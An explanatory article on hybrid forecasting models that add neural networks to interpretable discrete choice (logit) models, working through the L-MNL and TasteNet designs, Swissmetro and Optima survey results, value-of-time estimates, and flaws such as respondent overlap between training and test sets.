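# Hybrid models that join an interpretable choice or symbolic structure to a neural network, and what they cost in accuracy

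## What these hybrids are and the choice model many of them start from

Some forecasting models combine a readable part, whose terms and coefficients have a stated meaning, with a neural part, which is a neural network whose weights have no stated meaning. The readable part may be a statistical model of choice, a layer of named concepts or a set of rules. The neural part captures patterns that the readable part misses. Researchers build these hybrids for settings where a bad forecast does harm and somebody will want to check the grounds for a prediction before acting on it. The main application is predicting what road users will do, since a self-driving car has to anticipate where people will step. Hybrids are also used in travel planning and medicine.

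*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived, so 0.5 is guessing.) The project still chose logistic regression, because a separate rule-learning program had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real, since hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the care worked. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent people in danger home. The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and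 nobody could tell what else it had learned. Logistic regression had learned it too, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

*Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) describes a similar trade-off in predicting how people walk through crowds. Older hand-built models predicted each step from stated rules, such as keeping direction or avoiding a collision. An analyst could see why the model predicted a turn, but the predicted paths were often wrong. Neural networks later reduced the distance errors but did not show why they predicted a particular path.

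Designers join the two parts at different points. The most direct way is to have the readable part and the network each score every option and then add the scores, as Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020) do in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*. In TasteNet-MNL, one of several hybrids that *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) reviews, the network uses a traveller's characteristics to set the choice model's coefficients. In the design by Kothari and colleagues, a choice model selects a rough next step for a pedestrian, and a network shifts that step to an exact position. Other designs pass the prediction through a layer of named concepts or logical rules. Still others keep a readable model and a black box separate and route each case to one of them.

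Researchers disagree about how much accuracy these models lose by being interpretable. Kothari and colleagues say their model explains its predictions without losing accuracy, whereas *DeepLogit* (2025), a hybrid for choices among public transport routes, defines a "cost of parameter interpretability" and sets out to measure it.

### From utility to probability

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how someone picks one option from a finite set of alternatives, such as car or train, or a pedestrian's possible next steps. The economist Daniel McFadden gave these models their modern form while working on urban travel. According to McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, planners around 1970 relied on gravity models, in which the flow of travellers between two zones grew with the zones' size and shrank with the travel time between them. These models were of little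 use to a city that wanted to reroute a bus line or open a new railway. McFadden proposed modelling individual trips instead, and set out the statistics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits the psychologist R. Duncan Luce with deriving the central formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone.

McFadden's version starts from utility, a score for how much a person gains from an alternative. Write the utility of alternative i as

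Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, with Vᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

Here the x's are attributes of the alternative that the analyst can observe, such as travel time and cost, and each β is the weight on one of them. The term εᵢ stands for everything the analyst does not observe. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, attribute it to attributes missing from the data, differences in taste between people, measurement errors, and variables that only stand in for the real ones. The person picks the alternative with the highest U, so the randomness in the model reflects the analyst's ignorance, not random choice by the person. Economists differed on this point from the psychologists who had worked on choice before them, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000).

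To get probabilities, the analyst must assume something about the noise. The multinomial logit, the basic choice model, assumes that each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail to the right, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose that Uᵢ comes out at some value u. Alternative i wins if every other utility lies below u, and for alternative j the chance of that is exp(−exp(Vⱼ − u)). Because the draws are independent, these chances multiply. Weighting the product by the density of Uᵢ at u, and adding up over all possible u, gives

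P(i) = ∫ exp(Vᵢ − u) · exp(−S · exp(−u)) du, where S = Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

The substitution t = exp(−u) reduces the integral to exp(Vᵢ) times the integral of exp(−S·t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. So

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The choice probabilities take this simple form because the noise is assumed to follow a Gumbel distribution. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the model is a probit, and its probabilities require heavy computation when there are more than a few alternatives.

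Analysts estimate the coefficients β from observed choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the log-likelihood as large as possible. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all observed choices, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the alternative the person picked. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

### A car, a train and the last layer of a network

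For example, a traveller might choose between a 60-minute car trip for 20 francs and an 80-minute train trip for 10 francs, in a model whose fitted coefficients are −0.02 per minute and −0.05 per franc.

| | Time | Cost | Utility V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60 min | 20 francs | −1.2 − 1.0 = −2.2 | 0.475 |
| Train | 80 min | 10 francs | −1.6 − 0.5 = −2.1 | 0.525 |

The train is slightly more likely to be chosen, with a probability of 0.525. If the traveller takes it, this choice adds log 0.525, or −0.64, to the log-likelihood, compared with −0.69 if the two options were equally likely.

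Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives 0.4 francs per minute, or 24 francs an hour. This is the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the train becomes ten minutes slower and four francs cheaper, its utility in the model stays at −2.1. Planners care about the value of time because it lets them weigh the time a new line saves against what the line costs.

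The same calculation is a small neural network, as Sifringer and colleagues show. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and sums them to get the V's, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Most deep classifiers end the same way, except that a standard classifier has separate weights for each class, all applied to the same features. In the car and train example, both alternatives share the weights −0.02 and −0.05 and differ in their features. Sifringer and colleagues reproduce this with a small filter that holds the shared coefficients and moves from one alternative to the next.

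The two parts fit together easily because the softmax needs only a score for each alternative, whatever produced it. A designer can therefore add a network's output to V, or have a network produce the β's, and train everything with one loss by gradient descent. There is also a behavioural reason to combine them, since part of what the logit treats as noise is structure that the analyst failed to write down, and a network may be able to find it. Before such hybrids appeared, according to the EPFL thesis *Bridging Discrete Choice Modeling and Neural Networks*, researchers had mostly compared the two kinds of model and seldom combined them.

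### What "interpretable" means here

The word "interpretable" has many uses in machine learning. Sifringer and colleagues use it fairly strictly, for models whose parameters have a quantifiable uncertainty and an understandable link to the model's variables.

In the example, ten more minutes on the train lower its utility by 0.2, which multiplies the odds of choosing the train over the car by exp(−0.2), about 0.82. The uncertainty in each coefficient depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood around its maximum. If a small change in a coefficient makes the fit much worse, the data determine that coefficient precisely. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, measures this curvature and yields a standard error for each coefficient. With a standard error of 0.005, say, the 95 per cent interval for the time coefficient would run from about −0.03 to −0.01, and the analyst could reject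 the hypothesis that time has no effect. For the weights of a network, this calculation generally takes too much computation, and a single weight has no meaning on its own, so an interval for it would not be informative.

Checking the signs of the coefficients is cruder, but often the most useful test. Longer travel and higher fares should put people off, so a positive coefficient on either suggests a problem with the data or the model. The asthma weight had the wrong sign, and a doctor could spot that without knowing any statistics. Some hybrids build in this check by constraining the sign of an attribute's effect during training.

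Even in a plain logit, the size of a coefficient means little by itself, because the model cannot separate the scale of the utilities from the scale of the noise. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the utilities. Ratios of coefficients, such as the value of time, avoid this problem, which is one reason the transport literature reports them so often.

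A readable coefficient can also be wrong. Before BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, opened, McFadden's team used a logit to predict that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the real share in 1975 was 6.2. The prediction became famous, but McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and had predicted that buses would carry 14.9 per cent of trips when the real share was 12.2. The accurate BART figure hid these errors, but because each part of the model had a clear meaning, the team could later identify which assumption about travellers had failed.

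Interpretability in this sense differs from explaining a finished black box. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020), which compares neural forecasters of pedestrian movement, does the latter with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that works backwards from a trained network's output to assign each input a share of responsibility for it. In one scene, one network relied mainly on a distant pedestrian who was on a collision course, while another relied mainly on someone nearer who posed less of a threat. The technique works on any trained network of this kind, but the shares describe only one prediction in one scene. The network does not compute with them, so nobody can correct the forecast by editing a share. The β in a logit is part of the calculation, so changing it changes every prediction by an amount that can be calculated in advance. If the logit is joined to a network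 that also receives travel time as an input, though, the time coefficient may carry only part of time's effect.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit has a well-known defect that hybrids can inherit, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two alternatives' probabilities is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), because the sum in the denominator cancels, so the ratio depends only on those two alternatives.

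In the standard illustration, commuters split evenly between the car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the sensible forecast is one half for the car and one quarter for each bus, which is the answer given in *Nested logit models*, a set of EPFL lecture slides. The logit instead predicts one third for each, because it must keep the ratio of car to blue bus at one and give the two buses equal shares. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus. Similarly, adding a second, identical train to the example above lowers the car's probability from 0.475 to 0.311.

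The usual remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar alternatives into a group, or nest, and lets their noise terms correlate. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire give an example with three equally fast routes, two of which share most of their length. The probability of choosing the separate route is 1/(1 + 2^μ), where μ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the overlapping routes become more alike. This probability is one third when μ = 1, as in the ordinary logit, and approaches one half as μ approaches zero.

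Independence of irrelevant alternatives lets an analyst fit the model on a subset of the alternatives and still get consistent coefficients. Hausman and McFadden turned this into a test in 1984. If the coefficients shift systematically when some alternatives are left out, the assumption fails. The assumption looks doubtful for forecasting movement, because a pedestrian's possible next steps form a fan of directions and speeds in which neighbouring steps are very similar. Earlier choice models of walking used a cross-nested logit, in which an alternative can belong to several nests. Kothari and colleagues went back to the plain logit's assumptions when they added their network.

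A hybrid that ends in a softmax may or may not have the independence of irrelevant alternatives property. The property holds if each alternative's score depends only on that alternative and the person choosing, however complex the network is. If the network also uses the attributes of other alternatives to compute that score, the ratio of two alternatives' choice probabilities can change with the other options available, and the red bus can take its riders from the blue bus.

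### Measures of accuracy

For choices among a few alternatives, researchers mostly report the log-likelihood on data not used for fitting, along with the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the person chose the alternative the model ranked first. The hit rate is easier to understand, but it ignores how much probability the model gave each alternative. If one model gives the train a probability of 0.525 and another gives it 0.99, they score the same whether the traveller takes the train or drives, even though the second model is badly wrong if the traveller drives.

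The standard measures for path forecasts are two displacement errors, both in metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all predicted time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. A forecast that is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres over three steps has an ADE of 0.4 and an FDE of 0.6. *AC-VRNN* (2020), which presents a neural model that forecasts several possible futures, traces the ADE to work by Pellegrini and colleagues in 2009.

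These error measures can mislead because a person may pass an obstacle on either side, so a reasonable forecast can have a large error if the person takes the other side. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* therefore adds two collision rates. Col-I counts how often the main pedestrian's predicted path hits the neighbours' predicted paths, and Col-II counts how often it hits the paths the neighbours actually took. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses a measure close to Col-I. It draws a circle around each person and counts a collision when two circles overlap.

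Distance error and collision rate can rank models in opposite orders. On real scenes of interacting pedestrians in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, the hand-built Social Force model, which treats people as if forces pushed and pulled them, had an ADE of 0.89 metres and no predicted collisions. PecNet, a neural network, had an ADE of 0.57 metres, but its predicted paths collided in 15 per cent of scenes. A comparison based only on distance would strongly favour the network, which may be the wrong conclusion for a vehicle that plans around the forecast.

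Many forecasting models output several possible paths, and researchers score only the one closest to the truth. This "top-k" or "best-of-N" error shrinks as the number of paths grows. With twenty paths, a model that ignores its input and spreads its paths evenly in all directions can score well, so *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* recommends using three. A top-20 error is therefore not comparable to a single-path error, even on the same dataset.

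## Adding a neural term to the score of each option

The most direct hybrid is Sifringer and colleagues' Learning Multinomial Logit (L-MNL), which adds a neural network's output to the utility of each alternative in an ordinary logit. The coefficients stay in the formula, so an analyst can still divide the time coefficient by the cost coefficient to get a value of time. The variables given to the network determine whether that value means the same thing as in an ordinary logit.

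### How the two scores combine

The analyst starts by dividing the variables into two sets. The set X contains those whose effects somebody wants to read, such as travel time and cost. The set Q contains the rest, such as the purpose of the trip or the traveller's income. The utility of alternative i for person n is

Uᵢₙ = fᵢ(Xₙ; β) + rᵢ(Qₙ; w) + εᵢₙ

Here f is the interpretable part, a weighted sum with coefficients β, as in a logit. The neural part r has weights w. The noise ε has the usual Gumbel distribution, so the choice probabilities are a softmax of f + r.

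In the main experiments, the network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the Q variables and replaces a negative result with zero. A final layer combines the neurons' outputs into one number per alternative. With eight variables in Q and three alternatives, the network has about 1,100 weights, while f has nine coefficients. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and coefficients together to minimize a single loss, an approach called joint training. If Sifringer and colleagues had fitted the logit first and then frozen it, β would have kept the plain logit's values.

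In the earlier car and train example, suppose the network outputs +0.5 for the car and 0 for the train, because people with this traveller's characteristics tend to prefer driving.

| | Readable score f | Neural term r | Total | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2.2 | +0.5 | −1.7 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| Train | −2.1 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

The forecast changes from train to car, but the coefficients stay at −0.02 per minute and −0.05 per franc, so the value of time is still 24 francs an hour. Adding ten minutes to the train trip still multiplies the odds of choosing the train over the car by 0.82.

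The neural term does affect how many people would switch. One more minute of driving lowers the car's probability, P, by roughly 0.02 × P × (1 − P), or about half a percentage point when P is 0.475. With a neural term of +3 for the car, P would be 0.95 and the same minute would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The coefficients therefore show how a traveller trades time against money, but predicting how many travellers would stop driving if the road were slower also requires running the network.

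Sifringer and colleagues also expect the neural term r to improve the coefficients β. A plain logit leaves some structure in the error ε, which biases β if that structure is related to time or cost, or is similar for two alternatives. Moving the structure into r should leave noise that fits the logit's assumptions better.

### The condition that keeps β readable

The total effect of a variable x on utility is the sum of its effects through the two parts, ∂f/∂x + ∂r/∂x. For every variable in X, Sifringer and colleagues require that

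∂rᵢₙ/∂xᵢₙ = 0

so that the coefficient in f is the variable's whole effect. The simple way to guarantee this is to give the network no variable that is already in X. The analyst makes this division by hand when preparing the data, as the documentation of the model's code, *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Learning Representation*, explains.

In the example, suppose the network also receives the car's travel time and its output for the car is 0.01 × minutes − 0.1. For the 60-minute trip, the output is again +0.5 and the forecast is still 0.60. But an extra minute of driving now lowers the car's utility by only 0.01, because the network cancels half of the coefficient. The model's actual trade-off between driving time and money is therefore 12 francs an hour, while the ratio of the coefficients is still 24. Nobody could detect this discrepancy from the accuracy of the forecasts.

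The condition also prevents the network from correcting some common faults in the readable part. If the tenth minute of delay bothers people more than the first, a linear effect of time is wrong, and the network cannot correct it. The network also cannot learn that richer travellers care less about cost, because income in Q can only raise or lower an alternative's whole score. An analyst who expects such an interaction has to write it into f, as Sifringer and colleagues do in one of their models by dividing cost by income. The cost coefficient in that model remains readable, but income also enters the network, so the effect of income is split between the two parts.

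The variables can still be correlated, since a derivative holds all other inputs fixed. In the Swissmetro data, the main test of the model, the network receives the cantons where a trip starts and ends. According to the data description, EPFL's *Swissmetro* (2017), the survey team based travel times on assumptions about distance and charged the car a fixed 1.20 francs per kilometre. The two cantons therefore reveal a good deal about time and cost. This overlap is harmless in principle for a planner who wants to speed up the line between two given towns, because the cantons don't change and β gives the full effect of the minutes saved. It can still cause trouble during training, when the fitting procedure has to determine how much of a choice to attribute to β and how much to the network.

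### Earlier hybrids in marketing

Marketing researchers had joined networks to logits two decades earlier, to predict which brand a shopper would buy. Sifringer and colleagues consider this work the closest to their own. In 2000, Bentz and Merunka used a network to detect non-linear effects, then added those effects to an ordinary logit as new variables. The revised logit predicted slightly better than the original. They used the network only as a diagnostic tool, so the final model was readable throughout.

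Hruschka and colleagues kept the network in the model. In 2002 and 2004 they reported that neural utilities predicted brand choice better than linear utilities and two other flexible forms did, but they could not tell which factors were statistically significant. In 2007 Hruschka put the same variables into both a linear term and a neural term of a probit model. A coefficient in that model gives only part of a variable's effect, as in the example with 12 and 24 francs.

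Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in the first version of their hybrid. When both parts received identical inputs, the network captured their effects and every coefficient in the logit became insignificant. To avoid this, they gave the network only variables that the logit did not use.

### Results on the Swissmetro survey

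Swissmetro was a proposal for underground magnetic trains that would connect the main Swiss cities at up to 500 kilometres an hour. Nobody could observe people using it, so a survey team asked travellers what they would choose. *The acceptance of modal innovation* (Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay, 2001) explains that the team interviewed passengers on trains between St Gallen and Geneva, and wrote to motorists whose licence plates it had filmed on the motorways. Each respondent described a real trip, which software turned into nine hypothetical choices between the train, Swissmetro and, for car owners, the car, with varying times, costs and frequencies.

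Sifringer and colleagues kept the 9,036 answers for which all three alternatives were available, and used 7,234 for training and 1,802 for testing. Their plain logit has nine coefficients and follows the specification of Bierlaire and colleagues. One hybrid keeps all nine in the readable part and gives the network eight variables that the plain logit leaves out: trip purpose, travel class, ticket type, who pays, sex, income, origin and destination. Another keeps only time, cost and frequency in the readable part and moves everything else to the network. They also fitted a larger logit with all the variables and no network, and a model that feeds the plain logit's variables to both parts.

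| Model | Test log-likelihood | Published "value of time" | Time ÷ cost, francs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −1433 | 0.52 | 116 |
| Logit with all inputs | −1322 | 0.80 | 75 |
| Same inputs in both parts | −1257 | 0.78 | 77 |
| Hybrid, nine readable coefficients | −1181 | 0.88 | 68 |
| Hybrid, three readable coefficients | −1108 | 0.94 | 64 |

Across the test answers, the geometric mean of the probability given to the chosen option was 0.45 for the plain logit, 0.48 for the logit with all inputs, and 0.54 for the best hybrid. Guessing would give 0.33. The best hybrid's log-likelihood is 325 points higher than the plain logit's, but 111 of those points, about a third, come from using more variables. The other 214 are a fairer measure of what the network adds.

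Sifringer and colleagues claim that the hybrid predicts better "without sacrificing interpretability". This holds for the coefficients that remain, but the most accurate model has only three, compared with nine in the plain logit. The network now captures the effects of age, luggage and the annual rail pass, and an analyst can study these only by varying an input and watching the output. When Sifringer and colleagues did this, they found that age had an almost linear effect on the utilities, while income had a weaker and less regular one. These effects are averages over all respondents and can hide differences between groups. The Swissmetro comparison also lacks a matched baseline (the same model without its readable part), so it does not show whether keeping the effects of time and cost readable reduced accuracy.

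### Whether the new value of time is a correction

The value of time falls from 116 francs an hour in the plain logit to 64 in the best hybrid, although the published figures rise from 0.52 to 0.94. Those figures divide the cost coefficient by the time coefficient, which is the inverse of the usual definition and of the one that Bierlaire and colleagues use. The coefficients for time and cost are −1.34 and −0.695 in the plain logit, and −1.769 and −1.671 in the hybrid. The hybrid therefore implies that the plain logit overvalues faster trains by a wide margin, but a planner who relied on the published ratios would conclude that it undervalues them.

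Between the plain logit and the best hybrid, the frequency coefficient grows by 18 per cent, the time coefficient by 32 per cent and the cost coefficient by 140 per cent. A model that explains more of the noise is expected to have larger coefficients, but that alone would increase them all in the same proportion. Because the cost coefficient grows much more than the others, the plain logit probably underestimated how much people mind paying. One plausible reason is that it leaves out travel class and who pays for the ticket. First-class passengers and people whose employers pay may choose expensive options for reasons unrelated to price, which makes cost look like less of a deterrent than it is.

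Other models on the same data support this explanation. The logit with all inputs, which has no network, gives a value of time of 75 francs, about four fifths of the way from the plain logit's figure to the hybrid's. Sifringer and colleagues also fitted a panel mixture model, which gives 83 francs. It uses only the plain logit's variables but lets each person have a lasting preference for or against the car and the train. The survey design is another reason to trust the lower figures. The software varied times and fares systematically across each person's nine tasks, so the differences between those tasks don't depend on who the person is. A model that accounts for lasting differences between people relies more on this planned variation.

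The result is also fairly stable. The ratio hardly changed when Sifringer and colleagues varied the network's size between 10 and 200 neurons, and signs of overfitting appeared only in larger networks. *The Learning-MNL model*, a tutorial for the Choice-Learn software library, repeats the experiment on the same training and test files, with 200 neurons and nine readable coefficients. Its hybrid has a test log-likelihood of −1165 and gives a value of time of 63 francs an hour, compared with 112 francs for its plain logit.

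The direction of the change is probably right, though an analyst could have found most of it by adding the missing variables to a logit. The exact figure is less certain because nobody knows the true value for these travellers. The hybrid recovered known coefficients well in simulated data, but that does not show that its estimate is accurate for real people. The original study's values, between 67 and 73 francs, are close to the hybrid's, but they cover only business and commuting trips and are based on a somewhat different version of the data.

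### Why some coefficients lost their significance

In the hybrid with nine readable coefficients, three that were clearly significant in the plain logit no longer differ reliably from zero: the car constant, the annual pass and the seat layout in Swissmetro. The luggage coefficient, which applies to the car, changes from −0.114 in the plain logit to +0.116 in the hybrid and is significant in both. An analyst would conclude from the plain logit that luggage makes people less likely to drive, and from the hybrid that it makes them more likely to, which seems more sensible.

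The network's final layer has its own constant for each alternative. Raising the car's constant in f by 0.3 and lowering the network's constant for the car by 0.3 leaves every prediction the same. The car constant is therefore not identifiable, meaning that different values fit the data equally well, so its estimate in the hybrid has no meaning on its own, whatever its standard error.

Sifringer and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the network had learned the same information from related variables. For instance, people on holiday carry more luggage, and the origin, destination and purpose of a trip may reveal whether somebody has an annual pass. Two years later they played down this explanation. The correlations between the variables did not seem to be the problem, and the model with the same inputs in both parts kept most of its coefficients significant. They proposed instead that the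 plain logit's significant results may have resulted from its poor fit.

The 2018 explanation looks better for the annual pass. One of the network's inputs is the ticket type, and EPFL lists "annual season ticket" as one of its codes, so the network has nearly direct access to the information in the pass variable. A correlation table is a poor check for this kind of overlap because ticket types and cantons are arbitrary code numbers, and a network can extract much more from them than a linear correlation would suggest. The published table also shows a correlation of 0.90 between travel cost and the pass. This probably reflects the raw data, where a pass holder's train cost is the price of the annual ticket, whereas the models set that cost to zero. The Choice-Learn rerun also supports the 2018 explanation. Its time coefficient is within about 3 per cent of the published one, but its pass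 coefficient is 0.75 rather than 0.21, even though both fits use the same data, so the pass coefficient is poorly determined.

A coefficient can also be statistically significant in an unsound model. The model with the same inputs in both parts violates the readability condition, yet its time and cost coefficients have tiny standard errors. Sifringer and colleagues calculate these errors from the Hessian of β alone, which suggests that they hold the network's weights fixed. If so, the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the weights and makes the errors too small. The time coefficient has a standard error of 0.039 in the best hybrid and 0.051 in the plain logit, although the hybrid estimates far more parameters from the same answers.

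### The nested version

Sifringer and colleagues also built a nested version, the Learning Nested Logit. It keeps f + r as the score of each alternative but replaces the softmax with the nested logit formula, and learns the strength of each nest during training. For the Swissmetro data, they put the two existing modes, car and train, in one nest and Swissmetro in another. A nest's strength equals 1 when the noise terms of its alternatives are unrelated and grows as they become more correlated. It is the inverse of the μ in the earlier example of overlapping routes.

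| Model | Nest factor | Test log-likelihood, ordinary | Test log-likelihood, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 1.43 | −1433 | −1413 |
| Hybrid, four variables in the network | 1.37 | −1348 | −1340 |
| Hybrid, eight variables in the network | 1.01 | −1173 | −1173 |
| Hybrid, three readable coefficients | 1.00 | −1108 | −1108 |

Without a network, the nest improves the fit by 20 points. As the network receives more variables, the factor falls to 1 and the nest stops helping. This agrees with the argument about noise, that car and train looked alike because the logit lacked information about the people who preferred them, and that the nest made up for the missing information. The hybrid with eight variables in the network is the one that scored −1181 earlier. Sifringer and colleagues did not fix the random starting values, so differences of about ten points between fits may be due to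 chance.

The nest disappears, but this does not solve the red bus problem in general. The network's inputs are mostly facts about the traveller and the trip, so for any one person the ratio between two alternatives' probabilities hardly depends on which other alternatives are available. The network also has one output per alternative, so adding a second bus would require a new output and new data to train it.

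### A small survey where the network needed more guidance

Optima, a Swiss survey from 2009 and 2010, recorded trips people had actually made by public transport, by car, or on foot or by bicycle. After cleaning the data, Sifringer and colleagues had 1,376 answers, which is very few for a neural network. They used 1,089 for training and 287 for testing. They took strong measures against overfitting, such as randomly switching off 30 per cent of the neurons during training, and trained each model 100 times from different starting values.

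| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-built logit | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| Hybrid with the full expert logit inside | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| Small neural network alone | 86.1% | 81.3% |

On Swissmetro, moving variables from the readable part to the network gave the best forecasts. On this small dataset, however, a hybrid with only time, cost and distance in the readable part overfitted and predicted the test answers poorly, as did a full-sized network alone. With so few answers, the network cannot reliably learn the structure that the expert's formula supplies. Sifringer and colleagues therefore recommend expert modelling to constrain networks on small datasets. How much an analyst can safely leave to the network depends on the amount of data as well as on which effects they want to read.

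The small network alone was about two points more accurate than the hybrid, though its results varied more between training runs and it took more tuning. Two points are only six of the 287 test answers, and the hybrid's lead over the logit is seven. Training each model 100 times averages out the effect of the starting values, but not the effect of which people ended up in the test set. The Optima results are therefore not enough to rank the three models with any confidence, or to show that the hybrid lost accuracy by being readable.

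### People on both sides of the Swissmetro split

A more serious doubt about the Swissmetro results is that each respondent answered nine tasks. A respondent's age, income, ticket and trip stay the same across all nine, and in the best hybrid the seat layout is the only network input that varies from task to task. The neural term is therefore close to a fixed bonus or penalty on each alternative for each person. If some of a person's answers are in the training data, the network can learn which alternative somebody with those characteristics usually picks, and so predict that person's answers in the test data well.

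The sizes of the two sets show that at least one person is in both. After the same kind of filtering, *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) reports 1,004 respondents with nine tasks each, or 9,036 answers, which is the combined size of the two sets. If the split had kept each person's answers together, both sizes would be multiples of nine, but neither 7,234 nor 1,802 is.

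The sizes of the training and test sets don't show how many respondents have answers in both. A single respondent with seven answers in the training set and two in the test set would be enough to explain the sizes. But it seems more likely that Sifringer and colleagues drew individual answers at random. They mention no grouping by respondent, and *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024), which uses their data files, also treats the answers as if each came from a different person. With a random draw, almost every respondent in the test set would also be in the training set. If a fifth of the answers went to the test set, the chance that a test respondent's other eight answers all went there too is about 0.2⁸, or three in a million.

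Such a split especially favours the network. A logit with nine coefficients has little room to memorise individuals, and its average log-likelihood is −0.80 on both the training and test answers. The best hybrid averages −0.54 in training and −0.61 in the test. People's preferences also persist, which gives the network a lot to memorise. Allowing each person a lasting preference, as the panel mixture does, raises the training log-likelihood from −5764 to −4752 without any new variables.

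In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a different hybrid on the same survey. Its lead over the logit shrank when no respondent appeared in both the training and test sets. The L-MNL's 325-point lead therefore probably overstates its advantage for travellers outside the survey, whose choices a planner needs to forecast.

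## Letting the network set the coefficients or correct the scores

In the L-MNL, the network can raise or lower an option's whole score but cannot change how much a particular traveller minds delay. The score of one option also hardly depends on the other options. Other designs remove one of these limits by giving the network a larger role, which also changes what an analyst can learn from the coefficients.

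### Coefficients that differ from person to person

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, use a network to set the coefficients themselves. Their model, TasteNet-MNL, gives the network only the characteristics z of person n, such as age, income and trip purpose. The network's outputs are that person's coefficients, which then enter an ordinary logit:

Vᵢₙ = β(zₙ; w) · xᵢₙ + γ · f(xᵢₙ, zₙ)

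The first term contains the attributes whose coefficients come from the network, which has weights w. The second contains whatever the analyst prefers to specify by hand, with fixed coefficients γ. Training fits w and γ together. Han and colleagues describe the L-MNL as a narrower case, in which the network sets only each alternative's constant.

The earlier example was a choice between a 60-minute car trip for 20 francs and an 80-minute train trip for 10 francs. If the cost coefficient is −0.05 for everyone, and the network gives a manager a time coefficient of −0.03 and a student one of −0.01, then the manager's value of time is 36 francs an hour and the student's is 12. The probability of taking the car is 0.525 for the manager and 0.43 for the student. Anyone who knows the coefficients can check this arithmetic, but they can't check how the network arrived at the time coefficients.

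The design makes it easy to impose signs, because a final function can convert the network's raw output b into a coefficient that cannot be positive. One such function is −exp(−b), which is negative for any b, so that a raw output of 3.5 becomes −0.03. Another is −ReLU(−b), which leaves negative outputs alone and turns positive ones into zero. These functions rule out wrong signs for every future traveller, whereas a penalty during training would only discourage them. However, a positive time coefficient in a plain logit reveals a fault in the data or the model. With these functions, the same fault might produce a coefficient near zero, which is easier to overlook.

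Han and colleagues first tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices in which the value of time depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and interactions between them. Two logits that lacked some of the interactions predicted 72 per cent of the test choices correctly. TasteNet predicted 78.6 per cent, about the same as a logit with the correct formula. Its estimates of each person's value of time were off by 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the incomplete logits. Two further models let the time coefficient vary randomly between people. They fitted better than the incomplete logits but predicted no more choices correctly, because they used random variation to represent differences that income and working hours explained. The simulated travellers followed the kind of rule that TasteNet assumes, so the test shows that the network can find missing interactions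 when the rest of the model is right.

The second test used the Swissmetro survey, this time including people without a car. The comparison includes three increasingly detailed logits, the last of which contains every pairing of a characteristic with an attribute.

| Model | Test log-likelihood per answer | Test accuracy | Mean value of train time, francs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic logit | −0.755 | 66.0% | 80 |
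| Logit with some interactions | −0.720 | 67.8% | 103 |
| Logit with all pairs | −0.698 | 67.8% | 111 |
| TasteNet | −0.645 | 70.3% | 140 |

The logit with all pairs is equivalent to a TasteNet without a hidden layer, so the improvement from −0.698 to −0.645 is due to the hidden layer. This is about half of the total gain over the basic logit. The comparison does not include a plain neural network, so it cannot show whether keeping a logit at the end reduced accuracy.

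The gain is also probably overstated. Han and colleagues split the answers at random, so the same people appear in the training and test data, as they probably do in the L-MNL's test. The development set, used to choose the network's settings, has the same flaw, which may be why the best version had 80 hidden neurons and no penalty on large weights.

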